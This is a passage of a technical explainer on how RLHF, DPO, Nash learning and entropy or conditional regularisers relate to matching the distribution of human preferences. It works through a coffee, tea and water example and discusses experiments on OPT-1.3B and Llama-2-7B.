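In the drinks example at β = 0.1, if the target is the share of people who choose each drink, the corrected rewards are 0.110 for coffee, −0.085 for tea and 0 for water. These rewards change the optimum from 99.7% coffee to 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water. Tea now has a lower reward than water, although three times as many people want it, because the reference model suggests tea more than twice as often as people choose it.

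For the softmax target, log q is r minus a constant, so the corrected reward is βr − β log π_ref. Putting this into the objective gives

E[βr − β log π_ref] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β (E[r] + H(π))

The correction removes the reference model and leaves β times the entropy-regularised objective. Changing the reward is the same as changing the regulariser here, because the cross-entropy part of the KL penalty gives each response a fixed score, and we can count it as part of either. Only the entropy part scores a response by the policy's probability of producing it.

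When β is small, errors in the corrected reward change the optimum a lot. If coffee's reward were 0.160 instead of 0.110, the optimum at β = 0.1 would be 71% coffee, 22% tea and 7% water.

The developer must also be able to compute q, up to a constant factor, for every response the policy produces in training. A survey gives the share of people who hold each opinion, but not the probabilities of complete texts. Also, no finite reward can offset the infinite KL penalty on a response that the reference model never produces.

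Very small reference probabilities cause a similar problem in practice. Suppose the reference model produces a response once in a billion samples. At β = 0.1, the corrected reward adds a bonus of only about 2.1 to offset this low probability. But a training run that starts from the reference model would need around a billion samples to generate the response once and reward it.

### A target that nobody chose

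A new training method can also change the target without anyone intending it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. The training objective brings the model's probabilities closer to those of the copy. With an added KL penalty of weight β, they find that the optimum is

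π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(A(x,y)/(1 + β))

Here A(x,y) is the average increase in the log probability of y when the reference model is given a correct demonstration. It replaces the reward and favours solutions that resemble the demonstrations. Suppose the reference model produces one correct solution twice as often as another. If the demonstrations multiply the first one's probability by 4 on average and the second one's by 2, the ratio at β = 1 rises from 2 to about 2.8. Under the usual KL objective it would stay at 2, because both solutions are correct and get the same reward.

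Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to find paths through graphs that had several valid routes. The self-distilled models did well on their first attempt, but further attempts solved few more problems. They failed completely on a test set in which some routes were blocked and which therefore required a variety of strategies. In the researchers' simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded groups, self-distillation settled on one group at every KL weight they tried, while ordinary reward-based training covered both groups whenever the KL weight was positive.

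### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the KL optimum is also the basis of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler alternative to RLHF. DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. To derive it, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

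The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives a loss for each comparison:

−log σ(β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

DPO therefore has the same target and bias as RLHF with a KL penalty. Suppose two-thirds of the comparisons between coffee and tea favour coffee. The average loss is then smallest when the expression inside σ equals log 2. At β = 1, this makes the policy's ratio of coffee to tea 4/7, the same as at the KL optimum.

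We can derive a similar loss for any target of the form q exp(r/α) by replacing π_ref with q and β with α. For the softmax target, α = 1 and q is uniform, which leaves

−log σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) = −log [π(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x))]

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's probabilities as the strengths. It doesn't include a reference model, and it is minimised when the policy's ratio of coffee to tea is 2 to 1.

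Removing the reference model is not enough to match the target, however. SimPO, a popular method without a reference model, divides each log probability by the length of the response. Raheja and Pochhi give its loss as

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens and γ is a margin. Suppose γ = 0, β = 2 and both responses have 100 tokens. The loss then corresponds to an entropy weight of 2/100, and a 60–40 split becomes odds of about 600 million to one.

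#### Comparisons fix only ratios

All these losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses. If people compare coffee with tea but never compare either with water, a policy of 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water has the same loss as one of 6% coffee, 3% tea and 91% water.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, express the requirement as a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins two responses if the data include a comparison between them. To extend results about pairs to the whole policy, they assume that each prompt's graph is connected. They say that datasets with reasonable coverage satisfy this. That may be true of the responses in a dataset, but a real prompt has a handful of compared responses and far more possible ones. The loss does not constrain the total probability of the responses that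 were never compared.

The RLHF objective includes every response the policy can produce, because the reward model can score any text, even if some scores are poor guesses. In DPO, the reference model enters the loss only through the compared responses, so it doesn't constrain the probabilities of other responses. Those depend on where training starts and how the network generalises. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods like DPO need data covering the responses of every possible policy to guarantee convergence to the optimum, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only those of the optimal policy.

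#### When DPO and RLHF agree

Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives only under an extra condition. For every recorded comparison, the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Equivalently,

log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β

The drinks example violates this condition at β = 1. For coffee against tea, the left-hand side is log(2/7), or −1.25, and the right-hand side is −0.69. Yet DPO and RLHF both give a ratio of 4/7, as shown above.

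The discrepancy comes from the proof's assumption that the same response wins every comparison. Under that assumption, increasing the probability of the preferred response lowers the DPO loss, and Yang and colleagues use this to argue that the condition is necessary. But under the Bradley–Terry model, tea wins a third of the comparisons, and those comparisons push the policy in the other direction. The loss then has its minimum at the KL optimum, whether or not the condition holds.

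If coffee did win every time, the DPO loss would keep falling as coffee's probability rose relative to tea's, so it would have no minimum at any finite ratio, even if the condition held. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons would also keep increasing the difference in reward. Matching therefore depends on whether the data record people's disagreement. Many datasets contain only one label per pair, so the network can learn the proportions only from similar pairs with different winners.

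Still, the paper correctly points out that a policy trained with DPO can improve on the reference model and reduce the loss while giving the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues address this by adding a margin that pushes the policy further towards the preferred response. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method won 32.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 28.9% for DPO. As we saw earlier, though, a higher win rate is not evidence that a policy matches the target distribution better.

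### Ranking losses for other regularisers

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extend the link between RLHF and DPO to a broad family of penalties called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex function ψ and measures how far ψ(π) lies above the tangent to ψ at π_ref. Negative entropy gives the usual KL penalty, and the sum of squared probabilities gives Σ(π − π_ref)². If every response has a positive probability at the optimum, then

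r(x,y) = β [∇ψ(π)_y − ∇ψ(π_ref)_y] + λ(x)

where ∇ψ(π)_y is the derivative of ψ with respect to the probability of y. As in DPO, λ(x) cancels when we subtract one reward from another, so each penalty leads to its own loss on comparisons.

Mohri and Zhong prove that this loss has the same optimum as RLHF with the corresponding penalty, provided that people choose y_w over y_l with probability exp(−Φ(u)), where Φ is the loss function and u is the difference in reward. For the logistic loss, Φ(u) = −log σ(u), this is the Bradley–Terry model. A squared loss such as (u − 1)² does not give a valid choice model, because two responses with equal rewards would each win with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37, and these probabilities add up to 0.74 rather than 1.

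The proof also doesn't cover optima that give some option zero probability. With the squared-distance penalty at β = 1, the optimum for the drinks is about 42% coffee, 58% tea and no water, and the equation above fails for water.

Replacing π with the target q in the same equation gives the corrected reward for any of these penalties. For the squared distance, the corrected reward is 2β(q − π_ref), which at β = 1 is 0.8 for coffee, −0.8 for tea and 0 for water. This reward stays finite even for a response the reference model never produces. However, computing it requires the exact probabilities under q, not just their ratios. It would also be useless for long texts, whose probabilities might be around 10⁻³⁰, because the corrected rewards would be just as small.

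Mohri and Zhong focus on whether a low loss guarantees that a model ranks responses correctly, and they prove that it need not. If every model in a class gives two near-synonyms almost the same score, a model that ranks them wrongly can have nearly the lowest possible loss. To fix this, they propose a margin that is smaller for similar responses.

When the goal is to match a target distribution, it is often right for two responses to get nearly equal scores. A policy that splits two responses 49–51 when people split 51–49 ranks them wrongly but is only two percentage points off. Adding a margin to the loss can make the proportions worse. For example, subtracting a margin of 1 inside σ in the loss without a reference model turns a 60–40 preference into a policy split of about 68–32.

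## Preferences that do not follow the softmax rule

The entropy regulariser reproduces people's choices only if those choices follow the softmax formula for some reward function. People may choose by a different rule, and a population may hold preferences that no single reward function can represent.

### Replacing the exponential

Xiao and colleagues consider a more general rule that replaces the exponential with any positive, increasing function g:

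P(y | x) = g(r(x,y)) / Σ g(r(x,y′))

The first version of their paper gives a matching regulariser for this rule. They use the same differential-equation method as before and obtain

R(π) = −g⁻¹(π) + G(g⁻¹(π))/π + C₁(x) + C₂(x)/π

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g and G is a function whose derivative is g. If g is the exponential, g⁻¹ is the logarithm and the second term equals 1, so this is the entropy regulariser again.

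The simplest alternative is g(r) = r, with positive rewards. The formula then gives R(π) = −π + π/2 = −π/2, so the objective becomes the expected reward minus ½ Σ π².

Suppose coffee has a reward of 3 and tea a reward of 1, so the rule's target is 75% coffee and 25% tea. If the policy suggests coffee with probability p, the objective changes at the rate 2 − (2p − 1) = 3 − 2p as p rises. This rate is positive for every p up to 1, so the optimum is 100% coffee. With rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, the target is the same, but the rate is 1.5 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.75, so the optimum matches the target.

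The theorem is therefore false as stated. The three drinks show what goes wrong:

| Rewards (coffee, tea, water) | Target under g(r) = r | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 1.6, 1.3, 1.1 | 40%, 32.5%, 27.5% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 80%, 20%, 0% |

In the second row, every reward is higher by 1. This adds 1 to every policy's score, so the optimum stays the same, but the target changes.

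The proof goes wrong when it solves π = g(r)/S for the reward, where S is the sum of g(r) over all responses. The solution is r = g⁻¹(Sπ), but the proof uses r = g⁻¹(π) + c, with the same c for every response. The two agree if g is exponential, because g⁻¹ is then a logarithm, which turns the factor S into an added constant. Otherwise they agree in general only if S = 1, as in the first row. A developer could rescale the rewards to make S equal 1, but would first have to sum g over every possible response, and avoiding that sum was one of the main reasons to use the entropy regulariser.

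No other regulariser can rescue the general rule, unless it depends on the rewards. Adding a constant c to all the rewards never changes the optimum, so a target that always equals the optimum can't change either. This requires

g(a + c) / g(b + c) = g(a) / g(b)

for all a, b and c. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, g(r) = A exp(kr), and for these the matching regulariser is the entropy with a weight of 1/k.

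An easy way to reach the target, though, is to use log g(r) as the reward and keep the ordinary entropy bonus, because the softmax of log g(r) is exactly g(r)/Σ g(r′). For rewards of 3 and 1, the new rewards are log 3 and 0, and the optimum is 75–25.

This also shows that any pattern of choice under g could arise under the softmax rule with different rewards. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a better g might capture human preferences more accurately and so improve alignment. It might help a network of limited size to generalise from its training data, but the ratio between two responses' probabilities would still not depend on what else is available, so the nine tea sentences would still crowd out the one coffee sentence.

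### Reward plus noise

In a random utility model, each person chooses the response with the highest value of r(y) + ε(y), where ε(y) is noise that varies from person to person. Bradley–Terry is the case where the noise is Gumbel, and other noise distributions allow new patterns. Adding a constant to every reward leaves everyone's choice unchanged, so these models avoid the problem with the general rule above.

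To find the matching regulariser, let W(r) be the average value of the response each person chooses:

W(r) = E[max over y of (r(y) + ε(y))]

If we raise the reward of coffee by a tiny amount, the maximum rises by that amount for the people who choose coffee and stays the same for almost everyone else. So the derivative of W with respect to a response's reward is the share of people who choose that response.

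Now define the bonus

Ω(π) = min over r′ of [W(r′) − Σ π(y) r′(y)]

This is minus the *convex conjugate* of W. Setting r′ = r shows that no policy can score more than W(r):

Σ π(y) r(y) + Ω(π) ≤ W(r)

W is convex, so the minimum is at r′ = r if the derivative of the bracket is zero there. That derivative is the share of people who choose y, minus π(y). A policy that matches people's choice probabilities therefore reaches the upper bound, and if W is smooth, no other policy does. The mathematician Josef Hofbauer and the economist William Sandholm published this result in 2002, in work on how players learn in games.

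With independent Gumbel noise, W is log Σ exp(r(y)) plus a constant. Xiao and colleagues point out that the conjugate of this function is the negative entropy, so Ω is the Shannon entropy up to a constant.

The weak point of the Gumbel assumption is independence, which means that, after allowing for the rewards, a person's liking for one sentence suggesting tea is unrelated to their liking for another. In reality, a tea drinker will like all nine such sentences.

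A standard model in economics, *nested logit*, lets the noise for similar options move together. Group the sentences by drink, and let ρ be a number between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 all the noise is independent, and as ρ approaches 0 the noise within each group becomes identical. The strength of a drink is then

(Σ exp(r(y)/ρ))^ρ, summed over the sentences that suggest it

and people choose between drinks in proportion to these strengths. In the earlier example, the coffee sentence has a strength of 0.6 and each of the nine tea sentences has a strength of 0.4. Coffee still beats any single tea sentence 60–40, but the tea sentences together have a strength of only 0.4 × 9^ρ. Tea's total share is 86% at ρ = 1, 67% at ρ = 0.5 and 45% at ρ = 0.1. It approaches the intended 40% as ρ approaches 0.

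The matching bonus for this model is

Ω(π) = ρ × (entropy of the sentences) + (1 − ρ) × (entropy of the drinks)

The second entropy uses the total probability of each drink. When the policy makes one tea sentence slightly more likely, the gain depends on how often it already suggests tea in other words. We can't write such a bonus as a sum of terms where each depends on only one response's probability, so it isn't in the family of regularisers that Xiao and colleagues considered.

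It is also harder to use, because a developer has to estimate the total probability of each group of responses. The reward model has to change to match, because under nested logit a given difference in reward makes people more decisive between two sentences about tea than between one about tea and one about coffee. For most other kinds of noise, Ω has no simple formula, and its slope can only be found by working out the rewards at which people would choose each response with the same probability as the policy.

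### Cycles and compromises

A more basic difficulty arises when groups of people rank the responses differently. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of people rank coffee above tea above water, another third tea above water above coffee, and the rest water above coffee above tea. Two-thirds of people then prefer coffee to tea, two-thirds prefer tea to water, and two-thirds prefer water to coffee.

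No reward function can represent these majorities, because coffee's reward would have to be higher than itself. No policy can reproduce the 2-to-1 ratios either, because the three ratios of probabilities around the cycle must multiply to 1, and these multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives all three drinks the same reward, so it wrongly predicts a 50–50 split for every pair. Even so, its softmax target matches the true shares of favourites, because it gives each drink a third and each drink is the favourite of a third of the population.

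The opposite can happen too. Halpern and colleagues analyse a Bradley–Terry reward model that learns from a mixed population, has unlimited data and can give each response any reward. At the minimum of the loss, the average predicted chance that a response beats a randomly drawn alternative equals the true average. The rewards therefore rank responses by this average, which voting theorists call the *Borda score* and which favours compromises that most people find acceptable.

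Suppose 60% of people rank coffee above tea above water, and 40% rank tea above water above coffee. Coffee wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other drinks. Tea wins 40% of its comparisons with coffee and 100% with water, an average of 70%. The fitted reward model gives tea the highest reward, and the softmax target is 38% coffee, 51% tea and 11% water, even though most people like coffee best and nobody likes water best.

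*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* argues that this failure is less common in practice. Datasets usually record at most one label per pair, so each recorded comparison has one winner. If some response beats all the others in such data, the reward model gives it the highest score. But each label reflects only one person's judgment, so the winner in the data may not be the majority's choice in the population. When a pair has several labels, the paper recommends replacing them with the majority vote, which Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects already do.

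Majority voting helps if the aim is to find the winner, but it discards the information needed to match a distribution. In the 60–40 example, coffee would always beat tea and tea would always beat water in the relabelled data. The fitted reward differences would then grow without limit, and the softmax target would approach 100% coffee.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, cite a proof that the chance of preferences exactly fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward vanishes under the "impartial culture" assumption, which treats every ranking as equally likely. Real rankings are correlated, since almost everyone prefers a clear answer to nonsense, so the proof is weak evidence of how large the misfit usually is.

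### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, avoids fitting a reward. It trains a model to predict the probability P(y ≻ y′) that people prefer one response to another, and then treats training as a game between two policies:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

A policy wins half the time against a copy of itself, so the best guaranteed win rate is one half. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every response.

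For the symmetric cycle, the equilibrium is to suggest each drink a third of the time. This coincides with matching only because of the symmetry. Suppose the three groups, in the same order as before, make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population. Then coffee beats tea 65–35, tea beats water 75–25, and water beats coffee 60–40.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people whose favourite it is | 40% | 35% | 25% |
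| Softmax of the fitted rewards | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The equilibrium gives tea a probability of 20%, although tea is the favourite of 35% of people. In a cycle of three, each drink's equilibrium probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. Tea gets the least because water beats coffee only narrowly. The softmax target is much closer to the distribution of people's favourites, even though the reward model cannot represent the cycle.

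If one response beats every other, the equilibrium policy always gives that response. Such a response exists whenever preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and one response has a higher reward than the rest. With the original shares of 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water, the policy from Nash learning suggests coffee every time.

### Can a different payoff match the target?

Shi and colleagues ask whether the game would match a target if the payoff were some function of the preference probability, Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)). Nash learning uses Ψ(t) = t. If Ψ is instead the log odds, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so the game amounts to maximising reward.

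The game with payoff Ψ provably always selects a response that beats all others, when one exists, if and only if Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t > ½ and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½. Every strictly increasing payoff meets this condition, so with any such payoff the game puts all its probability on the winning response, which is coffee in the example. Only payoffs that are not strictly increasing could match the target.

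Their main theorem rules out the smooth ones. It starts from a target with positive probabilities π₁, …, πₙ for n responses and makes two assumptions about the payoffs:

- When both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C.
- When they give different responses i and j, the payoff is f(πᵢ/πⱼ), where f is smooth. Neither f nor C may depend on the target or on n.

The second assumption reflects that, under Bradley–Terry, comparisons determine only the ratios of target probabilities. By the theorem, no such payoff makes the target the unique equilibrium policy in every case.

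The proof begins with the opponent. If the target is the only equilibrium policy, it must earn the same score against every response j. Otherwise there would be room to change the policy without lowering its guaranteed score. Shi and colleagues then move a little target probability between two other responses and require the scores to stay equal. This restricts f to the form

f(u) = C₃ + C₂/u + k log u

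(Their proof removes the logarithm earlier, by taking a limit at u = 0 that need not exist. The next step removes it anyway.) Substituting f back, the target's score against response j is a constant plus

−k log πⱼ + [C + (n − 1)C₂ − C₃] πⱼ

For this to be the same for every j and every target, k must be zero and C₃ must equal C + (n − 1)C₂. But the constants can't depend on n, so C₂ must also be zero. That leaves f = C. All payoffs are then equal, so every policy is an equilibrium and the target is not the only one.

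If the payoff may depend on n, matching becomes possible. Shi and colleagues give the example of a payoff of −πⱼ/πᵢ when the responses differ and n − 1 when they are the same. Suppose the policy gives response i the probability qᵢ. An opponent who always plays j holds its score to

n qⱼ − πⱼ Σ qᵢ/πᵢ

The target scores zero against every response. Any other policy gives some response less probability than the target does, and the opponent can make that policy's score negative by always playing that response.

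This works for three drinks, but for text n is unknown and enormous, and the policy would receive its reward of n − 1 only when both players produced exactly the same response. The exception also doesn't help if the payoff is Ψ applied to the preference probability, because a response compared with itself then has the payoff Ψ(½) = f(1), which forces C₂ to be zero even if n is fixed.

### Adding a regulariser to the game

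The theorem covers games without a regulariser. Shi and colleagues leave regularised games for future work, along with payoffs that are continuous but not smooth.

For Bradley–Terry preferences, the entropy result from earlier settles one regularised case. Use the log odds as the payoff and give each player an entropy bonus. The payoff is r(y) − r(y′), so the whole objective separates:

(E[r(y)] + H(π)) − (E[r(y′)] + H(π′))

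Each player faces the entropy-regularised problem alone, and the only equilibrium is the softmax target, so adding the regulariser is enough to make matching possible.

The choice of payoff still matters. With the plain win probability and an entropy weight of one, the equilibrium for the original drinks is 39% coffee, 34% tea and 27% water. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so coffee's advantage in payoff is too small to outweigh the entropy bonus.

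The log-odds game doesn't need a reward function, so we can also apply it to cyclic preferences. For the 40–35–25 population, it gives about 38% coffee, 36% tea and 27% water. This is closer to the distribution of people's favourites than either the softmax target or the plain Nash equilibrium, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies how quickly an algorithm can learn the equilibrium of a regularised game from comparisons. Most earlier guarantees of fast learning relied on the formula for the KL optimum. Lee, Hong and colleagues prove similar guarantees for any strongly convex regulariser, including negative entropy, provided that preferences follow a particular model that allows cycles and that the data cover the responses well enough. The game's payoff is the win probability,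 so the result doesn't directly cover the log-odds game.

### What pairs of responses cannot reveal

Shi and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to define a preference-matching policy when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. One natural candidate is to give each response a probability equal to the share of people who like it best, but pairwise comparisons don't always determine these shares.

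Suppose the population consists of two equal camps. In one, 90% of people would choose coffee, 9% tea and 1% water. In the other, 1% would choose coffee, 9% tea and 90% water. Each camp follows the softmax rule exactly. Overall, 45.5% of people would choose coffee, 9% tea and 45.5% water.

In pairwise comparisons, the camps' preferences almost cancel out. Coffee and water each beat tea 50.5% of the time, and each beats the other half the time. A single reward function fits all three results exactly, and its softmax target gives tea 33%.

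A different population, in which everyone likes the three drinks about equally, would produce the same comparisons, but the right share for tea would be 33%. RLHF, DPO and Nash learning use only the proportion of people who prefer one response to another, so each would train the same policy for both populations, whatever the regulariser or payoff.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes *group preference matching* as a criterion for such cases, meant to ensure fairness across subgroups. It reports that standard RLHF fails this criterion. Developers who record each annotator's camp can fit a separate reward model to each camp, train a policy on each with the entropy bonus, and pick one policy at random for each answer. This gives 45.5% coffee, 9% tea and 45.5% water. Asking people to choose among all three drinks would reveal the same shares without identifying the camps, but if the options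 were full sentences, near-duplicates would again split the vote.

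## The entropy regulariser on real text

With three drinks to choose from, the entropy regulariser reproduces people's shares exactly. But when Xiao and colleagues used it to train OPT-1.3B, the text often became unreadable. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens it produced. A perplexity of 7 means about as much uncertainty at each step as a choice between seven equally likely tokens. On 12,500 test samples, the average perplexity was 2,343.56 with the entropy regulariser and about 7 with the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.15 and 5.48.

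### Why the exact regulariser favours nonsense

With OPT-1.3B's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, the entropy of a 256-token response is largest when every token is equally likely at every step, and it is then

256 × log 50,272 ≈ 2,771 nats

The KL-trained model's text had a log perplexity of about 2 per token, or roughly 507 nats (units of entropy using natural logarithms) over 256 tokens. So a policy that picks tokens at random gets an entropy bonus about 2,260 higher than one that writes ordinary text. The ordinary text would need an average reward higher by the same amount to make up for this.

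No reward model fitted to comparisons produces differences of that size. Under Bradley–Terry, a lead of 10 already means that people prefer one response to another by 22,000 to 1. Suppose that every readable response had a lead of 20 over every unreadable one, and that there were e⁵⁰⁷ readable responses. The softmax target would still give all the readable responses together a probability of about

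exp(507 + 20 − 2,771) ≈ 10⁻⁹⁷⁵

The nonsense therefore comes from the softmax target itself, which the regulariser reproduces correctly. This is an extreme case of the paraphrase problem, because each meaningless string has very little strength but there are so many that together they outweigh everything else. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that the reward model generalises badly to meaningless text, which would make the problem worse. But even an excellent reward model would need to give meaningful text a reward lead in the thousands.

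Neither language model got close to this optimum. Random text would have a perplexity of about 50,000 for OPT-1.3B and 32,000 for Llama-2-7B, which has a smaller vocabulary. Training starts from a model that writes readable text and stops after a limited number of steps, so much of the original behaviour can remain. The average perplexity also doesn't show how many of OPT's responses were bad, because a few very unpredictable ones can dominate it. If one response in 20 were random and the other 19 ordinary, the average would be about 2,500, slightly more than the reported figure.

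The examples that Xiao and colleagues print from Llama-2-7B are repetitive rather than random. They include a sentence about bird migration repeated word for word, and the word "thank" hundreds of times in a row. An entropy bonus should discourage this, because once a model has started repeating a word, the next token is almost certain. The repetition probably has another cause, such as unstable training.

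### Conditional preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose requiring a match only among the set M(x) of responses that count as natural text. A strict version would forbid every response outside M(x), but this adds a constraint for each forbidden response and is hard to optimise. They relax it by using the regulariser −log π inside the set and −log(π/ε) outside it, where ε is a small positive number. A smaller ε penalises responses outside the set more heavily.

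In the example with a reward lead of 20, a constant ε would have to be below about 10⁻⁹⁷⁵ for readable text to get most of the probability. Xiao and colleagues point out that a very small ε makes the numerical optimisation harder.

They therefore use the reference model for both choices. A response counts as natural if its reference probability is at least a threshold τ (which they write as α), and ε is the reference probability itself. This gives

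R = −log π(y|x), if π_ref(y|x) ≥ τ

R = −log π(y|x) + log π_ref(y|x), if π_ref(y|x) < τ

Responses above the threshold get the plain entropy bonus, while those below it get the KL penalty with β = 1.

#### The optimum

Let w(x,y) be 1 for a response above the threshold and π_ref(y|x) for one below it. Both cases then have the same form, and the objective for one prompt is

Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) + log w(x,y) − log π(y|x)]

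As in the earlier proofs, this equals −KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy, where

π*(y|x) = w(x,y) exp(r(x,y)) / Σ w(x,y′) exp(r(x,y′))

So the optimum is proportional to exp(r) above the threshold and to π_ref exp(r) below it.

For two responses above the threshold, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), the same as in the softmax target. Xiao and colleagues prove this theorem, which holds for any threshold. Two responses below the threshold have the same ratio as under the KL penalty with β = 1. If only y₁ is above the threshold, the ratio of its probability to that of y₂ is too large by a factor of 1/π_ref(y₂|x).

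The theorem doesn't determine the total probability of the responses above the threshold. With a constant ε, this total approaches 1 as ε goes to zero. This limiting argument doesn't apply when ε is the reference probability, but the formula for π* still limits the weight of nonsense responses. The reference probabilities add up to at most 1, so the combined weight of all responses below the threshold is at most exp(r) for the highest-reward response among them, however many there are.

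The drinks example shows the effect of the threshold. The reference model suggests coffee 20% of the time, tea 70% and water 10%, and the target is 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water.

| Threshold τ | Drinks above the threshold | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All three | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.15 | Coffee and tea | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.3 or 0.5 | Tea | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| 1 (the KL penalty) | None | 35% | 62% | 3% |

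At τ = 0.15, coffee is twice as likely as tea, as it should be, but water almost disappears. At τ = 0.3, the result is worse than under the KL penalty. Only tea is above the threshold, so the regulariser no longer scales tea down by its reference probability but still scales down coffee and water by theirs.

#### The jump at the threshold

A response whose reference probability is at or just above τ has a weight of 1, and one just below has a weight of about τ. A tiny change in the reference model can therefore greatly change a response's share. Suppose τ = 0.2 and coffee's reference probability is also 0.2, so it has a weight of 1 and gets 66%. If its reference probability fell to 0.199, its share would drop to 28%.

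Choosing ε = π_ref/τ instead would remove the jump, because the weight would then rise smoothly to 1 at the threshold. Coffee would get about 63% with either choice of ε. The theorem would still hold, since it doesn't depend on the value of ε.

### Thresholds for responses or for tokens

Xiao and colleagues define the threshold for complete responses but set it to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in their experiments. These values don't fit that definition, because at a perplexity of 7, a typical 100-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁵. For a response of that length to reach 0.1, its tokens would need an average probability of almost 98%. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, at most ten can reach 0.1, and at most three can reach 0.3.

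The models trained with the conditional regulariser differed a lot from those trained with ordinary RLHF. At β = 1, Llama-2-7B's responses averaged 108 tokens with the KL penalty and between 227 and 256 with the conditional regulariser. If the three thresholds were applied to complete responses, nearly every response would be subject to the KL penalty, and the trained models would hardly differ from ordinary RLHF.

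The thresholds therefore probably applied to individual tokens. Xiao and colleagues describe the KL penalty in RLHF as acting "at each token", and their entropy figures fit this reading. They report an entropy of about 1 for the KL-trained Llama-2-7B, whereas complete responses of that length and perplexity should have an entropy of 100 or more. But the May 2024 version of the paper does not state a rule for tokens, and its theorem is about complete responses.

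We can work out what such a rule would do. Each token tᵢ with a reference probability of at least τ adds −log π to the score, and each other token adds −log π + log π_ref. The −log π terms add up to −log π(y|x) for the whole response. If training maximises the sum over the whole response, the optimum is

π*(y|x) ∝ exp(r(x,y)) × Π π_ref(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where the product includes only the tokens below the threshold. Two responses match the target's ratio if all their tokens clear the threshold. (Otherwise they match only if their two products happen to be equal.) A single token with a reference probability of 0.01 makes a response 100 times less likely than the target requires, and ten such tokens make it 10²⁰ times less likely.

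The exact guarantee then covers very few responses. At τ = 0.5, at most one token can reach the threshold at each step, apart from an exact 50–50 tie. So at most one complete response consists entirely of such tokens, and the guarantee has no pair of responses whose ratio it could cover. At most three tokens per step can reach the threshold at τ = 0.3, and at most ten at τ = 0.1. In ordinary text, there are often dozens of words that would fit at a step, none with a probability as high as 0.3.

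The guarantee is strongest for responses that were already likely before reinforcement learning. This is a serious limitation, because the method was supposed to help with preferences that the reference model underrepresents. If each drink is a single token, coffee's reference probability of 0.2 falls below τ = 0.3, the threshold that worked best for Llama-2-7B at β = 1. Coffee then gets 28% instead of the 60% that would match people's choices.

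A much smaller threshold for complete responses would be a poor alternative. τ would have to be about 10⁻²¹⁶ to include typical 256-token responses at a perplexity of 7. This would also admit 100-token responses whose tokens had an average probability below 1%, many of which would be poor text. The jump at the threshold would also be a factor of 10²¹⁶. Thresholds for tokens avoid the dependence on length, but a natural sentence can contain several unusual words. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their way of deciding what counts as natural is somewhat arbitrary.

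### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues compared the conditional regulariser with the KL penalty on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. They used the public dataset full-hh-rlhf, which has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test cases. They used 20% of the training data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. Each reward model had the same architecture as the language model it scored, except for the final layer. They stopped training the reward models early to limit overfitting. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation with the standard settings of DeepSpeed-Chat, an open framework for RLHF.

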